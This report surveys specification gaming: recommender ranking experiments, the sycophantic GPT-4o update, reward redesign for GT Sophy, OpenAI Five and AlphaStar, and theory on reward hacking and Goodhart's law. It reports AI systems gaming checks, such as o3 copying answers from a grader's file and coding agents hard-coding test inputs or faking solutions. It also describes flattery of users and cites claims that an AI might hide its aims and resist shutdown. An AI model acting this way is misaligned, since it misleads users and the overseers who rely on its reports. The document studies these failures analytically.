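Changing how many hostile posts people see does affect their feelings toward the opposing party. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder 1,256 people's feeds on X for a week in the summer of 2024. People who saw far fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did on a 100-degree scale. Those who saw more such posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift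 with roughly three years of change in American politics, but that comparison reflects how slowly the national figure moves as well as the size of the effect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of five alternative rankers, run on Facebook, Reddit and X at once with 9,386 people over six months. Some rankers promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. Together they had a similarly small effect, narrowing the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

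Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders create feeds, so researchers could build their own engagement ranker. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady's team assigned 2,000 people to different feeds around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who saw the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not change how they posted, liked or shared.

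All these experiments change a few thousand feeds and leave everyone else's the same, so they could not detect any effect that comes from changes in what people post, like the Polish party's turn to negative posts. If engagement ranking has done large political damage, this is a likely way it happened.

### Making people easier to predict

Russell makes a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can learn what people like, but can get more clicks by also changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Since people with extreme political views are more predictable, he argues, the algorithm may push users toward the extremes. This is reward tampering in the terms of the DeepMind post on specification gaming, because the optimizer alters the preferences that its score depends on.

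The claim holds only if the ranker is rewarded for what the user does *later*. X's published formula scores each post only by the responses expected to that post, and treats the user as fixed. Such a ranker may still change people, as the experiment with X's two feeds suggests, but it doesn't select posts for that effect. Other systems come closer to what Russell describes. YouTube's engineers have reported using reinforcement learning to choose recommendations, and a version that planned over a long enough period could learn to change its users so that they engage more later. Micah Carroll, Russell and others showed in 2022 that this can happen with simulated users.

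Companies test rankers on different groups of users and keep the ones that bring people back. Over time, this selection could also favour rankers that make people more predictable, even if nobody intended it and each ranker is optimized only for the next post.

However, none of the experiments above measured whether real users became easier to predict. The YouTube studies and the finding that X's ranking did not increase polarization count against Russell's claim about extremes. He described a real incentive for a certain kind of optimizer, but nobody has shown that it affected how a deployed recommender behaved.

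### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chatbots can have the same trouble with user reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. People soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and congratulating users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

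In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't say how much the ratings contributed.

A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, and many of the people who gave OpenAI one no doubt liked the answer at that moment. But asking users for their opinion doesn't remove the problem of proxies, because someone with a bad business plan may prefer praise today and wish next year that they had heard the truth.

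OpenAI's checks missed the model's flattery. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model will not catch one that has learned to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive results over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

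### A disaster or a trade-off?

People worried about AI often cite recommenders as the clearest example of a proxy going wrong at scale, and much of this is right. The proxy was exact, the optimization was strong, and a large part of humanity used the system. It showed people political posts they said they didn't want. Companies usually checked new rankers against more engagement data, so the checks had the same flaw as the objective. The GPT-4o update fits the same pattern and took only days to go wrong.

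The more sceptical reading is that the measured effects are small, mostly between zero and a couple of degrees on a 100-degree scale, and that the systems may have done what their designers wanted. Social media companies sell advertising, so they wanted engagement itself. Facebook's managers heard their researchers' warnings and weighed them against the loss of interactions. On this view, the harm came from a commercial decision, and calling it specification gaming understates the responsibility of the people who made that decision. The companies also revised their objectives several times.

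The evidence is best on Americans' political attitudes, and there it favours the sceptics. Elsewhere the evidence is much thinner. In 2018 United Nations investigators said that social media had played a determining role in spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using it to incite violence. If its ranking contributed substantially, that would be a specification disaster by any definition. But Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and no experiment separates the effect of ranking hateful posts from the effect of leaving them up.

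The commercial explanation is also less complete than it seems, because a better objective may not cost platforms much money. In Brady's experiment, people enjoyed Bluesky more after the election with a feed that reduced the influence of the most extreme users than with the engagement feed. The alternative rankers that Stray and colleagues tested cut the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but raised it on X by 19.

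## Faults fixed before publication

YouTube and Facebook replaced their objectives after hundreds of millions of people had used systems that optimized the old ones, so outsiders could see the failures. A research team usually replaces a bad objective before anyone else hears of it. The team then reports the failed attempts only in an appendix, a talk or an interview, or not at all.

Suppose 20 teams each write an objective and start training, and the optimizer games the objective in eight of the projects. Six of those eight teams rewrite the objective and publish, and the other two give up. Readers see 18 papers about systems that work and none about gaming, although the first objective failed in 40% of the projects.

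The 40% is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. Collections of simulator anecdotes don't provide it because they have the opposite bias. But the developers of three celebrated game-playing systems have described some of what went wrong while building them.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI trained a neural network, GT Sophy, to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving game. Human referees called stewards penalize unfair driving in these races, so speed alone isn't enough to win. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that the rules are ambiguous and that stewards judge each incident in context. The game signaled to GT Sophy when two cars touched, but not who was to blame.

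The basic reward was for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and losing grip. Within a day or two of training, the network could lap faster than 95% of the human players in Sony's comparison data, but racing against other cars caused more trouble.

| Reward | What the car did | What Sony AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the track | Followed a fast opponent rather than risk a crash by passing | Added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it |
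| Penalty for every collision | Braked or gave way when other cars came near | Tried to penalize only collisions the car had caused |
| Penalties based on blame, in several versions | Pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively | Penalized every collision a little and clear offences more |

The equal penalty for losing ground prevented a loophole. Without it, a car could have earned reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same opponent, much as the CoastRunners boat scored points by circling its lagoon.

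Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes a car that the team trained with a very large collision penalty to show the penalty's effect clearly. The car perversely avoided collisions by not racing. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to go by, and then drove around the track alone.

The team had too few labelled collisions to train a network to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version of the rules left loopholes that let the car hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before a public event in July 2021, expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, tested the latest cars and said the stewards would disqualify them for poor sportsmanship.

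Sony AI changed the reward and trained new cars within the week. One of the new penalties grew with the square of the speed difference in a rear-end collision, so hitting a car while going 20 km/h faster drew four times the penalty of hitting it while going 10 km/h faster. The small penalty for any contact removed the loopholes because it didn't depend on blame. The same kind of penalty had made the early cars drive timidly, but by now the cars drove better in traffic and trained against a better mix of opponents. Their greater skill made a crude rule usable, contrary to the usual worry that stronger optimizers make such rules fail.

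GT Sophy lost the July event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. Sony AI then enlarged the network, adjusted some rewards and improved the training opponents. Before the October rematch, a committee reviewed statistics and videos of many trained versions, and test drivers raced against the finalists. GT Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52, but stewards still gave it two penalties for excessive contact in the last race, compared with one penalty and two warnings for the humans.

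Garfinkel argues that a system with a badly specified goal will simply be bad at its job. That argument fits the timid cars better than the aggressive ones, which were competent but unfit to race.

Wurman and colleagues mention in a single sentence that modelling blame more accurately made the cars "much too aggressive". Sony AI described the last-minute rescue in a blog post seven months after the paper came out. Its *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says the reward took years of repeated redesign, but doesn't say how many versions were rejected.

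### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, partly to find out how exploitable it was. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 29 teams beat it at least once.

A game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes and some 20,000 decisions per hero, which makes it hard to learn from the final result which decisions mattered. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues therefore rewarded their system both for winning and for many proxies for doing well, such as collecting gold, staying healthy and destroying towers. In a small experiment, a version rewarded only for the result still learned to beat a hand-written program, but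 much more slowly.

The networks could have gamed proxies like these. If both teams earn rewards for gold, for example, two copies of the same network might learn to collect it without fighting each other. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the other team's average reward from each hero's. Each unit of gold added 0.006 to a hero's reward, so if every hero on both sides collected 1,000 gold, each would gain 6 and lose 6, for a net reward of zero.

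Berner and colleagues say they chose the rewards once, at the start, using the team's knowledge of the game, and made only minor adjustments when the game changed. This is evidence against the idea that first attempts at a specification nearly always fail.

The OpenAI Five team saw one unwanted habit in training. All five heroes gathered on one of the Dota 2 map's three main paths and fought whoever came along, which earned high rewards in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two paths. The team began assigning heroes to paths at random and penalizing them for straying. A later experiment suggested this fix may not have been necessary.

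OpenAI Five also succeeded despite a serious mistake. OpenAI (2018) admitted that the version that beat amateur teams had a bug that imposed a large penalty on any hero who reached level 25. *jsevillamol's Shortform*, a forum post, offers this as tentative evidence that goals are less brittle than people fear. The evidence is fair but weak, because a team can avoid the penalty by winning before any hero reaches that level, so the bug may hardly have conflicted with the real goal.

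The proxies differed slightly from the goal. While looking into another problem, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The change barely affected the rewards, and Berner and colleagues think this is why training had never found it.

The most visible fault was in the rules rather than the rewards. A Dota team normally shares one courier, a creature that delivers items and can be killed. To simplify the game, OpenAI gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, and it also had to ban players from using these couriers as scouts or shields. According to *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018), the couriers brought so many healing items that the heroes could attack almost without pause, and many observers felt they weren't watching real Dota. OpenAI restored the single courier and retrained the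 program for less than a week before a major tournament in August 2018. The program lost both games there, although OpenAI didn't blame the change.

An earlier program for one-on-one games needed more repairs. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says much of the team's job was "seeing what the exploits were" and fixing them. Most of the exploits relied on gaps in the program's skill, like KataGo's trouble with rings. One professional won by buying an item unusually early, so the team added that purchase to the training games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that a leading player called a later version unbeatable. Visitors to a tournament then played over 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player led a growing crowd of the game's computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the program's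 tower fell.

Berner and colleagues are unusually open about their mistakes with OpenAI Five, and their paper has an appendix called "Bloopers". They also list the major changes they made during ten months of training, but the list leaves out changes they reversed and improvements to the reward weights, so it can't show how many times they revised the objective.

OpenAI trained a second version of OpenAI Five, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original, and Rerun beat the original in over 98% of games. A paper about Rerun alone would have described a system that worked on the first attempt.

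### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army that can grow to hundreds of units. Its basic reward, like AlphaZero's, was the result of the game.

AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that many observers complained it had won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any human could. He thinks the complaint is mostly right, though the comparison is harder than it looks. AlphaStar had met its objective, but people had hoped to see good strategy, and a win through inhuman reflexes was poor evidence of that.

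DeepMind dealt with this by restricting AlphaStar's actions. DeepMind (2019) says the later version had to view the game through a camera, as people do, and had tighter limits on its actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report that the limit was about 22 actions every five seconds and that a professional player approved the conditions. Loosening the limit made AlphaStar play worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest it may then have spent its training perfecting small fights rather than learning varied strategies. With the limit in place, it ranked above 99.8% of human players.

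DeepMind also made fault-finding part of the training. It trained "exploiters" to beat the main programs, which then had to learn to cope with those attacks. Some exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main programs, and others in the whole collection of past and present ones. The collection scored 6% on a measure of resistance to exploitation with the main programs alone, 35% with the first kind of exploiter added and 62% with both. The full training run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 versions.

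This amounts to hundreds of automatic retries. But KataGo's developers also trained it against known attacks, and new attacks still beat it. AlphaStar played its ranked games under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how easily people who played it repeatedly could exploit it. The public matches also can't show how many other limits on its actions DeepMind tried between the two versions.

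### When developers can try again

Pessimists about AI risk conclude from histories like these that the successes depended on the chance to try again, because first specifications often fail. Others reply that ordinary engineering removes such faults before anyone relies on the system, and that harm depends on the version people use. The designers of ACAS X, for instance, retuned its penalties repeatedly before any aircraft carried it.

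Both descriptions of what happened are reasonable, and GT Sophy supports both. The disagreement is about the next system and depends largely on whether testing will reveal that system's faults.

In the example of 20 projects, suppose all eight teams with flawed objectives fix whatever their tests reveal. If the tests catch 90% of the flaws, the teams release about one flawed system, and if the tests catch half, they release four. In both cases, readers see 20 apparent successes until someone discovers the remaining flaws, so readers can learn little from a run of successes about how good the tests were.

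Repairs can fail too. If each new attempt has a 40% chance of being flawed, regardless of earlier attempts, about 6% of projects will still have a flawed objective after three attempts and 1% after five. Developers usually learn from a failure, which should improve those odds, but Sony AI's successive blame rules all failed in much the same way.

The optimistic view therefore depends on tests that resemble real use. GT Sophy's aggression was obvious to expert human drivers, who were the kind of opponents it would face. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. The company could still withdraw the update because it controlled the model, but withdrawing it couldn't undo the effects of any bad advice people had already followed.

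Failed trials also have to be harmless and quick. Nobody gets hurt when a car crashes in Gran Turismo, but trials can still take too long. OpenAI made over 20 major changes to OpenAI Five. Retraining from scratch took two months, so doing it after every change would have taken about 40 months instead of ten. The team avoided this by developing ways to transfer what the old network had learned to the new one, which it called "surgery".

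Language models may make new attempts even easier. Sony AI's 2026 retrospective describes a system that turns a request such as "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions" into a reward function. Cars trained with these rewards could compete with GT Sophy. Developers could try many more rewards this way, but would still need good tests to tell which ones produce fair drivers.

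The pessimistic view is right only if some future system has serious faults that stay hidden until people depend on it, or does irreversible damage the first time it fails. None of these three games is evidence that such a system will exist. But skilled teams working on these narrow tasks sometimes needed several attempts, which would be worrying if developers had only one attempt with a more dangerous system.

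## What separates the successes from the failures

GT Sophy failed in its early versions and succeeded in later ones, so whether it counts as a success depends on the version. Many other optimizers have a similar history. The table therefore records the score each search optimized, what it could affect, what checked its results and what still went wrong, rather than labeling each one a success or failure.

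| Case | What the search scored | What it could touch | What checked the result | What still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go programs | The result of the game | Legal moves | The rules, at the end of each game | KataGo loses to ring attacks |
| Superoptimizers and AlphaDev | Correct output and speed | The instructions in one program | Provers, complete tests or compiler engineers | Verifier bugs let some wrong code through |
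| Ordinary compilers | Speed, with defined behaviour unchanged | The program's instructions | Tests and proofs of unchanged output | Passwords left in memory, deleted safety checks |
| GPU kernels | Speed, with matching output on sample inputs | The kernel, sometimes the timer and memory | The same samples, later hidden ones | Kernels that copied or replayed answers |
| Lean provers | A proof that Lean accepts | Proof steps | Lean's kernel, and experts who read the statement | Proofs of the wrong statement, kernel bugs |
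| AlphaEvolve | A number from scoring code | The proposed object | The same code, then mathematicians | Shapes that exploited rounding tolerances |
| AlphaFold as a predictor | Distance from known structures | Only its own prediction | New experimental structures | Disordered and heavily mutated proteins |
| Proteins designed against AlphaFold | AlphaFold's confidence | The whole sequence | Laboratory tests | Hardly any of the first designs dissolved |
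| AlphaChip | Estimated wirelength, congestion and density | Macro positions | Design software and engineers | Some layouts with long wires or late signals |
| Evolved creatures and circuits | Speed, height or a voltage | Simulator errors, or the laboratory's surroundings | Researchers who watched | Falling instead of walking, radios instead of oscillators |
| Cooling plants | Predicted energy use | Settings within fixed limits | Separate control rules | Limits that were missing or too strict |
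| Plasma controller | Errors in current, position and shape | Coil voltages | Experiments on the real tokamak | A less elongated plasma when the reward omitted shape |
| Collision advice for pilots | Expected cost of near collisions and alerts | A short list of instructions | Simulations and proofs before service | Unsafe advice in rare situations |
| Driverless cars | No complete score, with human driving as a guide | The car's path | Crash records and regulators, afterwards | Cars that entered closed freeway lanes |
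| Coding agents | Tests passed | Files, sometimes the tests | Hidden tests or a reader, sometimes nobody | Faked solutions |
| Recommender systems | Predicted engagement | The choice of posts, and indirectly users' habits | More engagement data | Political posts that people said they didn't want |
| GPT-4o update | User ratings, among other rewards | Its answers | Automatic evaluations and user trials | Flattery |
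| GT Sophy, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar | Wins, or proxies such as progress and gold | The game's controls | Expert players and public matches | Aggressive driving, exploitable habits |

Something went wrong in every row, but the failures vary greatly in severity. A lost game of Go harmed nobody, while the flattering version of GPT-4o was used by people who had stopped taking their medication.

### Four conditions

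The usual explanation of the successes is that their tasks were closed and exactly specified. That phrase bundles together four conditions that often come apart:

- the score equals what people want;
- the optimizer can't reach the scoring;
- something independent checks the results before anyone uses them;
- use resembles training.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers meets all four, since 13 tests cover every possible input. Few of the other cases do.

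Nearly every score in the table is exact, including predicted engagement, so exactness alone explains very little. It also matters whether the score measures the right thing. A compiler can follow the C standard perfectly and still leave a password in memory. But AlphaChip's score ignored timing, and the chips still worked. A wrong score can therefore be good enough, at least when slower checks follow and improving what it measures doesn't much worsen what it omits.

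Coding agents show why the scoring must be out of the optimizer's reach, since they can sometimes edit their tests or find the answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on realistic tasks with shortcuts available. One task asked for the identifiers of certain errors in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 model found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the identifiers from it, which took two steps instead of about eight. When that file was out of reach, the model did the task honestly.

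Across the benchmark, changes of this kind cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed their tasks as often as before. This result strongly supports keeping the scoring out of the agents' reach, although the models are now old and each attempted only 40 different tasks. Agents with more tools are harder to confine. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper, advises designers to add new checks whenever they add new tools.

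Independent checks are the main reason a flawed score wastes effort instead of causing harm. STOKE, AlphaChip and the protein designers searched with imprecise scores, but a prover, design software and a laboratory, respectively, caught the bad results. The companies behind the recommenders and GPT-4o relied largely on checks that had the same flaw as the score. One coding agent that Zhao and colleagues tested wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that hard-coded the test inputs, and only tests the agent hadn't seen could expose this.

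A system can fail even when its score is correct and it can't tamper with it. This happened to KataGo in Go, where attackers beat it by forming rings of stones that had rarely come up in its training. AlphaFold failed in a similar way when a search took it far from natural proteins.

The four conditions fit the known cases, but that proves little, because anyone can draw up conditions to fit a known list. Experiments that changed one thing are better evidence. When Thaman moved the grader's files, cheating fell. KataGo began to lose when Wang and colleagues changed its opponent. When Wicky and colleagues kept the protein backbones but replaced the sequences that the search had found, most of the new designs were soluble.

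### What happens to the things a score omits

In the ten-units example, maximizing √*a* reduced *b* to zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot maximizes a score that rises with each of *J* of these attributes and does not depend on the rest, where *J* < *L*.

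If the robot's search settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the score includes.

The damage depends on how bad that minimum is. With a true value of √*a* + √*b*, losing all of *b* still leaves 3.16. If instead *b* is drinking water and the true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, the starting point of 2 and 5 has a value of 2.30. The final value is −2.30 if the search can push *b* down to 0.01, and −6.91 if it can reach 0.0001.

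Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when an incomplete score can do unlimited damage like this. The robot must keep going until it approaches the highest possible score. The minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. And for any level of value, the achievable states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, because each further gain in a scored attribute is worth less while the robot keeps sacrificing other attributes.

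The harm disappears if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes alone, as it would with a lock on *b*. People can also keep updating the score so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't obstruct the updates. Sony AI could change GT Sophy's reward within a week because a racing game met those requirements well enough.

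Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender whose score includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out diversity and community well-being. Their model fits chip design less well, because wirelength and timing often improve together instead of competing. Reviewers raised a similar concern about how far the results apply to current systems, according to the summary of their reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020).

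### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that an incomplete proxy is rarely safe to optimize without limit. It calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks any two policies (ways of behaving) in the opposite order from the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because when the robot gains a point on the proxy, the owner can lose at most the 1 point for the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

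Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, even though they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. When the robot can use any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if it is useless because it gives every policy the same score. If the robot has to choose from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy between these extremes exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to that second result, ruling out lists whose policies differ in only one direction. It also shows that imperfect simulators have no matching guarantee, even when the list is finite.

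These theorems don't imply that a hackable proxy will be hacked. Such a proxy misranks some pair of policies, but the search may never come across that pair. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, even if its proxy would misrank that policy. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition clearly too restrictive. AlphaChip's score is hackable by this definition, yet Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of chips. However, Skalse and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

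An incomplete score almost never comes with a guarantee. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who use one have to limit what the optimizer can do or how hard it searches.

### When more search makes things worse

How hard a search can safely optimize a score depends on how large the score's errors can get. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals the true quality, except that one candidate in 10,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake.

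The best-scoring of 100 candidates will usually have a true quality of about 2.5. Among 100,000 candidates, about ten have the mistaken bonus, and the search picks the best of those ten, which has a true quality of only about 1.5. Searching a thousand times as many candidates therefore makes the result worse. The search needs about a million candidates to get back to 2.5, and it might never get back if the errors had no upper limit.

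Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a score depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. In the "weak" version of the law, further optimization becomes useless, and in the "strong" version it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a "benign" version, in which the score stops being informative but the true goal still reaches its maximum. AlphaChip's timing looks like the weak version, since better scores among good layouts were almost no help in predicting timing.

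*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI. It begins by arguing that training never fully achieves even a correct objective. The network may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, the training data differ from real use, and training stops before it finds the best weights. The total shortfall is the sum of these three errors, so it is zero only if all three are zero.

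They then argue that nobody can fully specify what people want from a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or predict when further optimization will start to do harm. They think strong Goodhart failure is a plausible default for such systems and want to limit how far these systems are optimized.

The premises are sound, but they support only a weaker conclusion. Every image classifier has all three training errors, yet most of its mistakes are harmless. More search made KataGo play better against the ring attack. Not knowing where the breaking point is gives people a good reason to go slowly, but it isn't evidence that the breaking point is close. In narrower tasks, people have often found it by experiment, as the protein designers did with 150 failed designs. The argument is stronger for open-world goals, where such an experiment might be dangerous or have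 no clear result.

### Wrong goals from right rewards

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes failures in which a system is trained with correct rewards and, in a new situation, keeps the skills it would need for the intended goal but behaves as if it had a different one. In one example, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could see its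 penalties accumulating. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they classify as a loss of skill.

More varied training can help. Another agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around, it kept gathering shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games switched to collecting apples once the monsters were gone.

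*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to pick A. On other questions, it could still choose A even when its written reasoning supported a different, correct option.

None of the cases in the table, including KataGo, is a clear example of this. A closed domain probably helps, because it offers fewer new situations in which a wrong goal would lead to different behaviour. Lean's kernel would also reject an invalid proof whatever goal the prover had learned. But these cases don't show how common the problem is in more open settings. The published examples don't either, since Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to display it.

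### Four readings of the successes

AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof searched on an enormous scale and delivered what people had asked for, which could be read as refuting the classic claim. But Yudkowsky had already made an exception for goals simple enough to write down in full, and searches did find perverse solutions where the score was incomplete, as in the boat race. AlphaChip supports this reading better, because its score was plainly incomplete. The reading is also a fair criticism of popular versions of the claim that leave out the exception.

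Others say the successes tell us little because the dangerous tasks are so different. Russell, who warned about unconstrained variables in 2014, takes roughly this view in *If We Succeed* (2022). He grants that AI with fixed objectives has been increasingly successful, but expects the approach to become untenable in real-world applications because people can't specify objectives completely and correctly. Yet optimizers have run cooling plants and tokamaks, which are part of the physical world, quite well within limits. Defenders of the view may describe every success as a closed task after the fact, so that nothing could count against them. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand which tasks they expect to go wrong.

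A more optimistic view is that people can specify what they need, often by letting a system learn it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues for something like this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She responds to the thesis that human value is fragile, so that leaving out one ingredient, such as a dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. She says faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, and listing human values from memory invites the same kind of mistake. AI that learns from plenty of examples may come close enough to human values, though nobody knows how close it needs to come.

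AlphaFold supports her point about learning from examples, since nobody wrote down the rules of protein folding. But searching for AlphaFold's highest scores produced proteins that failed, which is a strong counterargument. An image generator is built to produce typical faces, not to search for the picture that scores highest for looking like a face. Learned values might therefore be good enough for a system that imitates people but still be a poor target for a powerful search.

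Grace also questions whether useful AI has to maximize anything. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which reliably bring about some result without looking for new ways to do so. Such a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would have no reason to find a strange route to tidiness or to make itself more single-minded. She adds that employers often prefer predictable workers, so the market may favour systems like this. Even a true maximizer may have only short-term aims. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources for future games.

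*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, applies a similar argument to existing programs. A chess program doesn't look for more games to win, set traps for weak opponents or object when the other side makes an illegal move. Many different goals would lead to the same chess moves, and training on chess doesn't favour the few that would look like trying to win in the wider world.

In the discussion below the post, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, agrees about the danger but gives a different reason why chess programs are safe. The staff member says these programs do pursue goals, but have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all and confirm that none is harmful. The staff member also guesses that most theorem provers are safe, though that depends on how they work. People can't list the outputs of a general-purpose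 system in this way.

Other critics reject Grace's case more broadly. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different argument for AI risk avoids them.

The dispute over goals matters less for perverse solutions, because search alone can produce them. Karl Sims's creatures had no plans, yet they fell over instead of walking. Bostrom's further claim, that an AI would hide its aims and resist being switched off, does require planning about people. AlphaZero and AlphaFold are no evidence against that claim, because they could not plan about people. Coding agents come closer to this kind of planning. In Gui's tests, nearly every model looked for answers that he had removed, which involves at least some reasoning about where people keep things.

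### How far one success should shift the odds

The classic claim, as interpreted here, is that strong optimization of a slightly wrong objective usually leads to perverse solutions. Even its defenders expect exactly specified games to go well, so a clean success in a closed domain should be about as likely whether the claim is true or false. This report uses probabilities of 0.90 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false, though both numbers are guesses.

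By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds against the claim by the ratio of these probabilities:

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

After one success, someone who began at 50% would end at about 48.6%. Ten independent successes would shift the odds by a factor of about 1.7 and lower that person's probability to 37%. But the real successes are far from independent. AlphaZero, AlphaDev and AlphaProof share a method, a developer and the same favourable conditions, so together they provide much less evidence than three independent tests. Teams also fix many faults before publication, which makes a published success likely under either hypothesis. If its probabilities under the two hypotheses were 0.98 and 0.99, each success would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.01.

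A case is stronger evidence when the two sides predict different outcomes for it. AlphaChip is better evidence against the claim than AlphaZero, because AlphaChip's score left out much of what engineers wanted. The slow checks after placement weaken that evidence, since they would have kept a layout that scored well but worked badly out of production.

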